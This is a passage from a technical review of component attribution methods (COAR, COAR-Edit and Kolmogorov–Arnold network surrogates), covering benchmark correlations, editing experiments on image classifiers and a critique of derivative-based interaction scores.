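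*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides component attribution methods into those that perturb components, those that use gradients, and those that fit a linear model to the network's behaviour. COAR fits a linear model. Shah and colleagues compared it with one method based on perturbation and three based on gradients, each of which also gives one score per component:

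- Leave-one-out ablates each component alone and uses the change in the margin, *f*(*z*, {*i*}) − *f*(*z*, ∅), as its slope.
- Gradient times parameter estimates the same change without running the ablation. It multiplies the gradient of the margin with respect to the component's weights by the change that the ablation would make to those weights.
- Neuron conductance builds on integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. It scores a component by how much of the resulting total flows through it.
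- Internal influence also uses integrated gradients, but applies them to a layer's activations as if these were the input to the rest of the network.

Leave-one-out resembles activation patching, and gradient times parameter resembles attribution patching, but here leave-one-out and gradient times parameter act on weights rather than activations. Neuron conductance and internal influence were not designed to predict the effects of ablations, so their low scores on this test are weak evidence of how well they serve their original purpose.

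### How well the scores predicted new ablations

COAR had the highest average correlation for every network and every ablation fraction in the main comparison. The values below come from the plots in the conference version of Shah and colleagues' paper. Its text gives the first two COAR values as 0.74 and 0.70, which differ from the plotted values by 0.01.

| Network | Fraction ablated in the test | COAR | Leave-one-out | Gradient times parameter | Neuron conductance | Internal influence |
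|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
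| ViT-B/16 | 7.5% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The advantage over leave-one-out is largest for ResNet-50, at 0.65 against 0.34, and smallest for the transformer, where even the gradient estimate, which takes little compute, reached 0.54. Shah and colleagues describe the decline at larger fractions as graceful and cite the CIFAR-10 network, whose correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as the fraction rose from 10% to 15%. Correlations fell more for the ImageNet networks, to 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.58 for the transformer when the fraction doubled from 5% to 10%. The correlations for leave-one-out fell even faster.

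The comparison favours COAR in that its training data were collected at the smallest ablation fraction tested for each network, whereas leave-one-out measures every effect in the intact network. Leave-one-out is exact by definition when only one component is ablated, so its predictions must become more accurate than COAR's at some small enough fraction. The results support COAR for predicting the effect of ablating hundreds or thousands of components together, but they don't show that its scores are better estimates of what a single component does in the intact network.

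On ResNet-50, COAR beats leave-one-out even when it uses less computation. Leave-one-out needs one run for each of the 22,720 filters, and Shah and colleagues found that COAR still did better with 20,000 runs, a fifth of its usual data, even though 20,000 measurements are too few to determine 22,720 slopes uniquely. On CIFAR-10, COAR beat leave-one-out with a tenth of its usual data, but that was still 5,000 runs, compared with about 2,300 for leave-one-out. Cutting the CIFAR-10 data to a fifth lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65.

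COAR also seems to be more consistent from image to image than leave-one-out. For five randomly chosen ImageNet images, Shah and colleagues report correlations between 0.66 and 0.77 for COAR and between 0.28 and 0.61 for leave-one-out. For five CIFAR-10 images, the correlations were between 0.78 and 0.82 for COAR and between 0.56 and 0.71 for leave-one-out.

Scores computed on the intact network are similarly weak at finding GPT-2 small's backup heads. Gong and colleagues got 0.665 from a refined form of attribution patching, on the same measure that gave single ablations 0.603. Two scores computed with the name movers already ablated reached 0.758 and 0.767, while comparing each head's effect with the name movers intact and ablated reached 0.941. They studied one circuit in one model and did not test COAR. COAR's random samples include ablated states, but very few contain any particular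 one. When 5% of a large set of components is ablated, three given components are all ablated in only about 12 of every 100,000 samples.

### Language models, other tasks and milder ablations

COAR works on language models without modification. For GPT-2, Shah and colleagues treated 64,512 weight vectors as components and used 1,000 short synthetic stories as examples. For Phi-2, the examples were 500 yes-or-no questions about passages of text. They ablated 2.5% of the components in each training run and used 200,000 runs per example for GPT-2 and 100,000 for Phi-2.

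| Model | 1% ablated | 2.5% ablated | 5% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Phi-2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The correlations for GPT-2 are higher than for any of the three main image classifiers, possibly because averaging the margin over a whole story smooths out nonlinear changes at single tokens. Shah and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and give no baseline results for them, so it isn't clear how close simpler scores would have come to the same accuracy. Both models are also small and old by current standards.

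COAR's correlations on other vision tasks were in the same range as in the main experiments. For the chest X-ray classifier, the correlation was about 0.7 with 5% of the filters ablated and 0.6 with 10%. For CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written labels, it was close to 0.7 with 3% of components ablated. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.8 on training images and on six artificially corrupted versions of the test set, depending on the fraction ablated.

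Shah and colleagues also tested two other CIFAR-10 networks. A vision transformer gave 0.65, and a fully connected network with one layer gave 0.85 with half of its 3,072 neurons ablated. If those neurons form a single hidden layer, each logit is a weighted sum of their outputs, and zeroing a neuron removes one term. The margin could then depart from additivity only when the strongest wrong class changes, so the second result is more a check on the method than evidence about deep networks.

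Milder ablations were easier to predict. When Shah and colleagues halved activations in the CIFAR-10 ResNet instead of zeroing weights, the average correlation was above 0.75 at most fractions between 1% and 40%. With zeroing, it had fallen to 0.68 at 15%. This is consistent with milder ablations producing smaller interactions.

The accuracy of the predictions also depends on the training fraction. On ResNet-50, slopes fitted to 5% ablations predicted the effects of small ablations better than slopes fitted to 10% ablations did, but predicted the effects of large ablations worse. The algebra for a pair of components implies this pattern.

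### The case for a misspecified surrogate

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is wrong, because a deep network contains highly nonlinear interactions. They see no obvious reason in advance why a sum of fixed effects should predict the network's ablated outputs well. They defend the method on empirical grounds, since its predictions correlate with the real outputs across many networks and tasks despite this "evident misspecification".

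The declining correlations are evidence that the linear model is misspecified. If a network's margin were a sum of separate component effects, the correlation for random sets of a fixed size would equal the correlation, across components, between the true and estimated slopes, and would be the same at every ablation fraction. Noise from a limited number of runs would lower it equally at every fraction. A correlation that changes with the fraction must therefore come from joint effects, which include changes in which wrong class is strongest. Shah and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the decline and suggest that decision trees or kernel methods might predict the outputs better.

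One practical reason to still start with a linear surrogate is that it needs fewer runs than one with pairwise terms. For ResNet-50, 100,000 runs are enough to estimate the slopes usefully, but far too few to estimate a term for every pair of filters. Each image needs its own measurements, so scores for 1,000 images require 100 million forward passes, which Shah and colleagues list as a main limitation. Using a half or a fifth of the runs reduces the compute in proportion, with only a modest loss of accuracy.

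Linear scores are also easy to read and compare because each image has one number per component. A reader can sort the components for an image or the images for a component. For six randomly chosen ResNet-50 filters, Shah and colleagues looked at the images on which each filter supported the correct answer most. One filter's top images showed purple flowers, another's showed watch faces and a third's showed glass-shaped objects. At least two of the others had dissimilar top images with no obvious theme, so a single score per filter doesn't guarantee that the filter has a single meaning. Most individual effects are small, and even the largest scores for these six filters were only about 0.02 to 0.04 of margin.

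The full list of scores for an image can also serve as a description of the image. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, images with similar lists tended to show similar backgrounds, hair colours or accessories, and in one case the same person in different poses. This qualitative result comes from a handful of examples, but it suggests that predictions for images that look alike to people often depend on the same components.

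A linear surrogate is also easy to optimise. To find the *k* components whose joint ablation would raise a margin most, a researcher sorts the slopes and takes the *k* largest. With interaction terms, the best pair might not contain the best single component, and finding the best set of *k* may require searching a huge number of combinations. The sorted list is only as good as the additive approximation, but the researcher can check it with little compute by ablating the chosen set and running the network.

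### From scores to edits

COAR-Edit uses this property to change a network's behaviour without further training. It searches for a set of components whose ablation changes the output on certain target examples while leaving it nearly the same on reference examples. Shah and colleagues call an edit effective if the average absolute change in the output is at least *δ* over the targets and at most *ε* over the references, with both thresholds chosen by the user.

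The procedure begins by computing COAR slopes for a small number of target and reference examples. For each component *i*, it then calculates a *t*-statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two averages relative to the uncertainty in that difference:

*τᵢ* = (*μ*_T − *μ*_R) / √(*σ*²_T/*n*_T + *σ*²_R/*n*_R)

Here *μ*_T and *σ*²_T are the average and variance of the component's slopes over the *n*_T target examples, and *μ*_R, *σ*²_R and *n*_R are the same quantities for the reference examples. COAR-Edit ablates the *k* components with the largest *τ* to raise the output on the targets, or the *k* with the smallest *τ* to lower it. One can choose *k* using a validation set.

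For example, suppose that ablating a filter raises the margin by an average of 0.03 over ten target images and 0 over fifty reference images, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01. Its *τ* is 0.03 / √(0.0004/10 + 0.0001/50), or about 4.6. A filter whose ablation raises the margin by an average of 0.03 in both groups has a *τ* of zero, because ablating it would change the references as much as it would help the targets.

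With only one target example, the target variance is zero and *τ* is no longer a real significance test. It measures how unusual the component's slope is for that example compared with the references, which is still a reasonable way to rank components.

### Five editing tests

Shah and colleagues tried COAR-Edit on five kinds of task, and used two datasets for one of them.

| Task | Components ablated | Accuracy on the targets | Accuracy elsewhere |
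|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a single error (ResNet-50) | 3 in the main example | wrong to right | 75.36% to 75.18% (median over many edits) |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" (ResNet-50) | 8 | 66% to 20% | about the same |
| Help the worst group in Waterbirds (ResNet-50) | 210 | 64% to 83% | no lower on average |
| Help the worst group in CelebA (ResNet-50) | 26 | 47% to 85% | 5% lower on the test set |
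| Remove a backdoor (ResNet-18) | 25 | 37% to 84% | 89% to 88% |
| Resist misleading text in images (CLIP) | 300 | 51% to 89% | about the same |

#### Single errors

In the main example of a corrected error, ResNet-50 had labelled a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Zeroing three filters, with 50 random images as references, corrected the label. Shah and colleagues repeated this for every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, with a separate edit for each, and the median edit lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. More than a quarter of the filters chosen were in the last convolution layers of the network's three final blocks.

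The ballpoint pen edit hardly changed the average margin over the validation set, but Shah and colleagues show individual images whose margins rose by up to 3.59 or fell by up to 5.44. The most affected images tended to contain similar objects, such as other pens. Because large rises and falls can cancel out in an average, a stable average doesn't show that an edit meets the formal definition of effective, which uses absolute changes.

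#### Forgetting a class

The edit for "chain-link fence" used ten images of fences as targets and 50 random images as references. It also worked on other kinds of image. On a dataset of sketches, accuracy for the class fell from 54.9% to 27.5%, while accuracy over all classes stayed at 24.5%. On a set of altered images, such as scenes at dusk or in water, accuracy for the class fell from 70.3% to 42.9%, while accuracy over all classes stayed at 60.8%. Similar edits with 15 filters worked for folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers.

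"Forgetting" is a strong word for these results, because an accuracy of 20% is far above the 0.1% that random guessing would give among 1,000 classes. The test also doesn't show whether the network has lost its information about fences or only uses it less, and a little retraining might restore the class.

#### Groups with low accuracy

The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird images pasted onto photographs of land or water, and most waterbirds in the training set appear over water. Networks learn to rely on the background and do badly on waterbirds over land. CelebA poses a similar problem when the task is to recognise blond hair, because few of the blond people in the training images are men. For each dataset, Shah and colleagues took the worst-performing group as the target. They used 10 target and 10 reference images for Waterbirds, and 20 of each for CelebA.

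They describe the improvements as comparable to those from specialised training methods. The edits don't require group labels for the whole training set, which is a practical advantage. But they chose the number of filters to ablate by tracking the accuracy of the worst group on a validation set, so the method still needs group labels for that set. On CelebA, the edit lowered overall test accuracy by 5%, even though the average over groups rose from 84% to 90%. The two can move in opposite directions because overall accuracy gives more weight to large groups.

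#### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. Shah and colleagues added a small blue square to half of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10. The trained network tended to label any image with the square as an aeroplane, and adding the square to test images reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. They chose which filters to ablate by comparing a few images with and without the square. Ablating them raised the correlation between the network's outputs on the two versions of an image from 0.41 to 0.92.

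This shows that about 1% of the filters accounted for most of the backdoor's effect. However, the method needs examples of the trigger, so it can help remove a known backdoor but not discover an unknown one.

#### Misleading text

CLIP can mistake a household object for a taxi if the word "taxi" appears in the image. Such text reduced its accuracy from 95% to 51% when added digitally and to 54% in photographs of real written labels. Shah and colleagues used only digitally added text to choose the 300 components to edit, about 0.4% of the total, but the edit also raised accuracy on the real labels to 86%. This is some of the better evidence that COAR-Edit can find components involved in a general behaviour, although the dataset has only 180 images of objects.

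### What the edits say about the scores

Shah and colleagues present COAR-Edit as a test of whether COAR scores are useful in practice and whether large networks can be edited without gradients, not as a leading editing method. They write that ablation alone is probably not the most effective way to edit a network, and that restricting edits to ablations is a significant limitation. Zeroing a filter removes everything it does, while fine-tuning can adjust part of its function. They suggest combining the scores with gradient-based methods for finer changes.

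The tests support both points, but they don't show how much the edits depend on using COAR. Shah and colleagues compared COAR with leave-one-out and the gradient methods on prediction, but didn't report edits chosen with these other methods, which take less compute. Ablating only three or eight filters also leaves the network much closer to intact than the ablations on which COAR had its largest advantage did. Leave-one-out scores might work nearly as well for such small edits, which would be easy to test.

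Researchers also disagree about whether locating a behaviour helps to edit it. Shah and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that locating factual associations in language models doesn't necessarily help to change them. Shah and colleagues see their own results as evidence for the opposite view, and suggest that the answer depends on how well the localisation method captures causal effects and how hard the edit is. Their five tasks all involve image classifiers, so their results don't directly contradict the finding about facts in language models.

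## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks as nonlinear surrogates

COAR's predictions became less accurate as Shah and colleagues ablated more components, which suggests that components have joint effects that a sum of separate scores can't represent. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) can represent such effects. It is a neural network in which each connection applies a learned function of one variable and each node only adds its inputs. In *High-Order Component Attribution via Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025), Mammeri and Gagné replaced COAR's linear fit with a KAN and used derivatives to score interactions. An ordinary neural network could also fit the joint effects, but the main attraction of a KAN is that a person can plot each learned function and perhaps replace it with a formula.

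### Curves on connections, sums at nodes

In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and each node adds up what it receives and applies a fixed curve to the total. A KAN learns the curves and puts them on the connections. If a layer has inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its node *j* computes

*y*ⱼ = *φ*ⱼ₁(*x*₁) + *φ*ⱼ₂(*x*₂) + … + *φ*ⱼₙ(*x*ₙ)

Every connection has its own curve *φ*, and the next layer applies further curves to these sums. The nodes never multiply, but a KAN can still compute a product by combining squares:

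*x*₁*x*₂ = ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ½(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)

One node adds *x*₁ and *x*₂, and another adds their squares. The next layer takes half the square of *x*₁ + *x*₂ and subtracts half of *x*₁² + *x*₂².

The name refers to a theorem that Kolmogorov proved in 1957, building on work with Arnold. It states that any continuous function of *n* variables between 0 and 1 can take the form

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Σ *Φ*_q(Σ *φ*_qp(*x*_p))

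where the outer sum has 2*n* + 1 terms and the inner sum runs over the variables. This has the shape of a KAN with two layers. However, Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, stress that KANs take inspiration from the theorem and do not implement it. The theorem's inner curves are the same for every function *f*, whereas a KAN learns all its curves from data, keeps them smooth and can have more layers. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a KAN of practical size will fit a given function well.

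The original KANs build their curves from B-splines. *CS-PIKAN* (2026), which applies KANs to physical equations, gives the form of each curve as

*φ*(*x*) = *w*_b·*b*(*x*) + *w*_s·Σ *cᵢBᵢ*(*x*)

Here *b* is a fixed smooth function, often SiLU, *x*/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Each *Bᵢ* is a bump, usually made of cubic pieces that meet at the points of a grid. Training sets the two weights and the coefficients *cᵢ*. Each bump is zero outside a short stretch, so changing its coefficient alters the learned curve only there, as *Hybrid Parallel Bessel KAN Model* (2026) explains. A grid with *G* intervals needs *G* + 3 cubic bumps.

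### Mixed partial derivatives as interaction scores

Mammeri and Gagné's method has four steps for each example:

1. Perturb the network's components in many combinations and record the output each time.
2. Fit a KAN that predicts the output from the perturbations.
3. Approximate the KAN by a symbolic formula.
4. Differentiate the formula with respect to two or more components to get their interaction score.

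The result of the last step is a mixed partial derivative. For two components, it measures how fast the slope in one variable changes as the other increases. Suppose the drop in the output score is

*D* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂

Ablating either component alone lowers the score by 1, and ablating both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The derivative with respect to *x*₁ is 1 + 2*x*₂, so ablating component 1 lowers the score by 1 when component 2 is on and by 3 when it is off. Differentiating again with respect to *x*₂ gives the interaction, 2. If the KAN predicts the margin instead of the drop, the interaction's sign reverses.

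The same calculation works for larger groups when the formula contains only products of different removal indicators, as the Möbius expansion does. Differentiating with respect to the indicator of every component in a group, then setting all indicators to zero, gives that group's Möbius term. The derivative can have a different value when other components have already been removed. For three components that can each do a job alone, *D* = *Lx*₁*x*₂*x*₃, and the mixed partial for components 1 and 2 is *Lx*₃. This derivative is zero in the intact network and *L* once component 3 is off.

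The paper's abstract reports that, in preliminary results on standard image classifiers, the KAN predicted component counterfactuals more accurately than linear attribution and made it possible to extract higher-order interactions. It gives no figures for the improvement. Mammeri and Gagné also suggest that the formulas could support formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically. A proof about a formula would apply to the network only if someone could also bound the difference between the two.

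### The problem with on/off inputs

A KAN is not limited to products of indicators, and this causes trouble when the inputs are only ever 0 or 1. The data then test each first-layer curve at just two points. Whatever its shape, a straight line through those points gives the same predictions:

*φ*(*x*) = *φ*(0) + (*φ*(1) − *φ*(0))·*x*, for *x* = 0 or 1

A single-layer KAN is therefore a linear surrogate that can make the same predictions as COAR. In a deeper KAN, the first layer still computes weighted sums of the indicators, so all the nonlinearity comes from the curves in later layers, whose inputs can take many values.

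A bend in a curve between 0 and 1 changes the derivatives but not the predictions. In the example above, suppose a KAN passes each indicator through a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1 before computing the formula. All the curves below fit the four possible ablations perfectly.

| Curve applied to each indicator | Drops for none, 1, 2, both | Mixed partial at the intact network | Mixed partial halfway (both at 0.5) |
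|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3*x*² − 2*x*³ | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| SiLU, rescaled to reach 1 at *x* = 1 | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 0.94 | 2.05 |

The curve 3*x*² − 2*x*³ is flat at both ends, so its mixed partial at the intact network is zero even though the interaction is 2. More ablations of the same kind would not distinguish these curves. The choice between them depends on the starting values, the fixed curve *b* and any penalty in the fit. On a grid from 0 to 1 with five intervals, two of the eight cubic bumps are zero at both ends, so the data do not affect their coefficients. A penalty on curvature would favour straight lines and recover the right answer here, but making the first layer linear would give the same result.

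Approximating the curves with formulas doesn't solve the problem either. A straight line, an exponential and a sine can all pass through the same two points but have different slopes at zero, so the interaction score depends on which formula the software picks.

The data constrain the later curves better, but even their derivatives are less reliable than their values. Researchers often train a KAN on a coarse grid and then refit its curves on a finer one. *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs* (2026) notes that this refit approximately preserves a curve's values but preserves its higher derivatives much less well. *CS-PIKAN* points out that the second derivatives of cubic splines vanish outside the grid. In component attribution, if every training run ablates 5% of the components, the sums inside the KAN for the intact network may fall outside the range that training covered. An interaction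 score at that point could be zero because the splines end there, whether or not the components interact.

### Finite differences and graded ablations

One remedy is to avoid derivatives and apply the definition of the interaction directly to the surrogate's predictions *g*:

*g*(1, 1) − *g*(1, 0) − *g*(0, 1) + *g*(0, 0)

This finite difference equals 2 for all three curves in the table. It is the average of the mixed partial derivative over all values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1, so the derivative can be 0 at one point and 4.5 at another. Computing the finite difference for a group of *r* components takes 2^*r* predictions from the surrogate but no further runs of the real network.

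The researcher must choose which of the other components to ablate when computing the difference. If none are ablated, the surrogate may again be extrapolating. It seems safer to draw random sets of about the size used in training, compute the difference with each set ablated, and average the results. This average describes the interaction in a partly ablated network, which may differ from the interaction in the intact one.

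Another remedy is to ablate components by degrees. A researcher can multiply a component's output by 1 − *t*, where *t* = 0 leaves it intact and *t* = 1 removes it, and sample many values of *t*. The first-layer curves then have data along their whole length, and the derivative at *t* = 0 describes how the network responds to slight changes. But this response can be very different from the effect of removal. Suppose two redundant components each supply a signal of 1 − *t*, and the network needs a total signal of at least 1. With a loss of *L* when the signal is gone, the drop is

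*D* = *L*·max(0, *t*₁ + *t*₂ − 1)

Small reductions have no effect, so the mixed partial derivative at the intact network is zero. Removing both components still causes a loss of *L*, and removing either one alone causes none, so the interaction is *L*. A derivative would therefore miss the kind of backup that motivates a nonlinear surrogate. A finite difference between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 would detect it if the data included complete removals.

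Graded ablations also have many more possible combinations to sample. They are best suited to studying how a small adjustment to one component changes the effect of adjusting another. Finite differences computed from on/off data correspond more closely to the effect of removing components.

### Parameters and runs

Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, give the full dimensions of a KAN surrogate. It has *n* inputs, hidden layers of 16 and 8 nodes, and one output. That makes 16*n* connections into the first hidden layer, 128 into the second and 8 into the output. Their grid has five intervals, so each connection needs eight bump coefficients, plus one weight for a straight line that replaces SiLU. The total is

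9·(16*n* + 136) = 144*n* + 1,224 parameters

Laatu and colleagues needed at most 32 inputs, or 5,832 parameters. The table applies the same design to the networks from the earlier sections and compares it with the number of runs Shah and colleagues used per image.

| Components | *n* | Parameters in the KAN | Runs per image for COAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 blocks | 16 | 3,528 | – |
| ResNet-50 convolution layers | 49 | 8,280 | – |
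| ResNet-18 filters | 2,306 | 333,288 | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 filters | 22,720 | 3,272,904 | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 weight rows | 82,944 | 11,945,160 | 200,000 |

For the filters of ResNet-50, the KAN has about 33 parameters for every run, and each image needs its own KAN. The parameter count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because with on/off inputs only the slope of each first-layer curve matters. A linear first layer would still need 16 slopes per filter, or 363,520 in all, compared with 22,720 for COAR. As with linear models, penalties can make it possible to fit a KAN with fewer runs than parameters, but the data would then determine much less of the result.

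The number of hidden nodes also limits which interactions the KAN can represent, because every interaction has to pass through the 16 nodes of the first hidden layer. At any one point, the mixed partials can match at most 16 separate redundant pairs, meaning pairs whose members interact with each other but with nothing else. If a network with 22,720 filters contained 100 such pairs, the KAN would need at least 100 nodes in that layer, and about 20 million parameters, to match them all.

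For 16 blocks, a KAN with 3,528 parameters is easy to fit to several tens of thousands of runs. But a researcher who can do that many runs could measure nearly all the possible ablations and would need the surrogate mainly as a summary. KANs are better suited to the 49 convolution layers, where the KAN can still be small but there are far too many possible ablations to measure.

Splines are also slow to compute. In the setup that *InKAN* (2026) profiles, evaluating the spline bumps takes 91% of the time for a forward pass through a KAN layer. A surrogate with on/off inputs can avoid most of this computation in its first layer by storing each curve's value at 0 and 1. Noorizadegan and colleagues collected comparisons with ordinary networks and found that KANs tend to match or beat plain ones on accuracy, often with slower training, but that studies designed for fairness reach divergent or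 contradictory conclusions. If a KAN surrogate beats a linear one, the gain may therefore come simply from being nonlinear, so a small ordinary network is a useful control.

### A test on particle jets

Laatu and colleagues applied derivative scores to networks that classify particle jets. They perturbed the input particles, not the networks' internal components. The results show how a KAN surrogate behaves with a few dozen continuous inputs, but they don't directly test attribution to filters, heads or layers.

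A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a high-energy collision. Its energy tends to gather in one or more prongs, depending on what produced it. A light quark or gluon gives one prong, a Z boson that decays to quarks gives two, and a top quark gives three. A jet tagger is a classifier that uses a jet's particles to infer what produced it. Laatu and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer tagger on up to ten types of jet. One used standard attention, and the other was the Particle Transformer, which adds physical information about each pair of particles to the attention calculation. They trained 20 networks of each kind at each of four depths.

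For each jet, they added Gaussian noise to the particles' momenta and recorded the change in the tagger's output logit. They fitted a KAN to 50,000 such perturbations, used 5,000 more to choose among three configurations, and tested the chosen KAN on another 10,000. The table gives the median *R*² on the test perturbations, with the mean in brackets. Each value summarises 1,000 jets, 50 from each of the 20 networks.

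| Tagger | Blocks | One prong | Two prongs | Three prongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 1 | 1.000 (0.999) | 1.000 (0.999) | 1.000 (0.998) |
| Standard attention | 2 | 0.999 (0.997) | 0.998 (0.996) | 0.998 (0.996) |
| Standard attention | 4 | 0.927 (0.893) | 0.866 (0.842) | 0.908 (0.878) |
| Standard attention | 8 | 0.875 (0.776) | 0.852 (0.725) | 0.878 (0.749) |
| Particle Transformer | 1 | 1.000 (0.999) | 1.000 (0.999) | 0.999 (0.998) |
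| Particle Transformer | 2 | 0.995 (0.970) | 0.999 (0.998) | 0.995 (0.968) |
| Particle Transformer | 4 | 0.998 (0.977) | 0.998 (0.995) | 0.996 (0.983) |
| Particle Transformer | 8 | 0.995 (0.980) | 0.990 (0.971) | 0.993 (0.981) |

The KANs fitted the Particle Transformer well at every depth. For standard attention, the fit worsened with depth, and at eight blocks some jets had much poorer fits than the typical one, which lowered the means. The near-perfect fits to the one-block taggers are not very impressive, since those taggers were right only about 53% of the time on average. The best eight-block taggers reached 81.9% accuracy with standard attention and 82.8% with the Particle Transformer.

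Laatu and colleagues don't report a linear baseline or the size of the noise. Both omissions matter because any smooth function is approximately linear under small enough perturbations. Suppose each variable in the earlier formula, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The linear terms have variance 2*σ*² and the interaction has variance 4*σ*⁴, so a linear fit explains 1/(1 + 2*σ*²) of the total variance, which is 98% at *σ* = 0.1 but 33% at *σ* = 1. An *R*² of 0.99 could therefore mean that the KAN captured strong interactions, or that there was almost nothing nonlinear to capture. It is also weak evidence that the second derivatives are right, because a surrogate with no interactions might score nearly as well.

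Laatu and colleagues also compared the interaction scores with a known physical quantity, the two-point energy correlation of a jet. This is a sum over pairs of particles, where each pair contributes the product of the two particles' shares of the jet's momentum, multiplied by the angle between them. A similar three-point quantity sums over triplets. For each jet, they took the 256 pairs with the largest contributions and compared their ranking with the ranking by the KAN's mixed partial derivatives. They did the same for triplets, using third derivatives.

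For two-prong jets, the average rank correlation was about 0.3 for the Particle Transformer and about zero for standard attention, both with eight blocks. For triplets in three-prong jets, the correlations were weaker, but still positive for the Particle Transformer. Laatu and colleagues conclude that the pairwise information built into the Particle Transformer brings its interactions closer to the physical ones. This is plausible, though a rank correlation of 0.3 leaves most of the ordering unexplained.

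Differences in surrogate quality are another possible explanation. At eight blocks, the KANs fitted standard attention much less well, and errors in the derivatives would push its correlation towards zero. The trend with depth is ambiguous for the same reason, since adding blocks lowered both the correlation and the quality of fit for standard attention, while both stayed fairly steady for the Particle Transformer. Comparing only jets with equally good fits would help to separate the two explanations.

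Checking the scores directly would also have taken little extra compute. Estimating every pairwise interaction among 32 particles at a fixed step size takes 529 runs: one for the original jet, 32 for single particles and 496 for pairs. Adding every triplet brings the total to 5,489, still far below the 50,000 runs used to fit the KAN. If the differences measured in these runs matched the KAN's, that would be better evidence for the interaction scores than a high *R*².

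### Are the formulas readable?

The usual way to turn a KAN into a formula treats each connection separately. Software samples the learned curve, fits every function in a library to it (for example *a*·sin(*bx* + *c*) + *d*), and keeps the best match. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses. Several functions often fit a curve about equally well, so a different random seed or grid can change the choice. Functions that fit equally well can also have different effects once the rest of the KAN processes their output.

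Their alternative tests each candidate function inside the whole KAN. It replaces the curve on one connection with a function from a library, briefly retrains the network and records the error. After trying every function, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves to the next connection.

Sovrano and colleagues compared the procedures on ten physics equations with known answers, using a library of 25 functions. They varied the random seed, the width of the KAN, the strength of its penalty and the number of pruning rounds. The standard procedure could be very unstable. For one equation, its squared error over three seeds averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210, while in-context selection averaged 0.735. For another, the median error across settings was 0.0992 with the standard procedure and 0.000248 with in-context selection. In-context selection had the lowest median error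 for seven of the ten equations. For the other three, the best method was fitting each curve separately in a KAN that used Gaussian bumps instead of splines.

These were favourable conditions, because every target had a short formula and continuous inputs. We have no reason to expect that a short formula exactly describes how a classifier's margin responds to ablations. The better procedure is also slow for large surrogates. Trying 25 functions with 100 training steps each takes 2,500 steps per connection. A KAN of Laatu and colleagues' design has 392 connections for 16 blocks, so it would need about a million steps per image. For 22,720 filters, it has 363,656 connections and would need about 900 million. Pruning could remove many of these connections, but each removal adds another approximation.

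Formulas may fit the curves well only because the grid is coarse. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) built a small language model with KAN layers and examined all 884,736 curves in them. They then tried to fit the 50 most active curves in each layer with six simple functions, such as a cubic or a sigmoid. With a grid of two intervals, between 93% and 97% of these curves could be fit with an *R*² above 0.99. The share fell to 18.7% with five intervals and 13.3% with ten, although the language model's loss was about the same at all three grid sizes.

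With only two intervals, each curve is a mixture of five bumps and SiLU, so it almost has to look simple. Alves and Vicente conclude that the high coverage comes from the small grid and is not a general property of trained KANs. They also warn that a close fit over the observed range doesn't identify a law, since low-degree polynomials approximate most smooth curves well on a short range. Their KANs were parts of a language model, so the percentages may not apply to surrogates. But a surrogate with a coarse grid could also produce simple formulas whose form reflects the grid more than the network under study.

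Simple measures of a curve's size can also mislead readers about its importance. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* reports that magnitude-based scores become unreliable when the input coordinates shift. Changing the coding of an ablation so that 1 means "kept" instead of "ablated" has this effect. Suppose a component is ablated in 5% of the runs and its curve under the original coding is *φ*(*x*) = *x*, so the curve's average size is 0.05. Under the new coding, the curve −*x* gives the same predictions once a constant elsewhere absorbs the difference, but its average size is 0.95, so the component looks 19 times as important.

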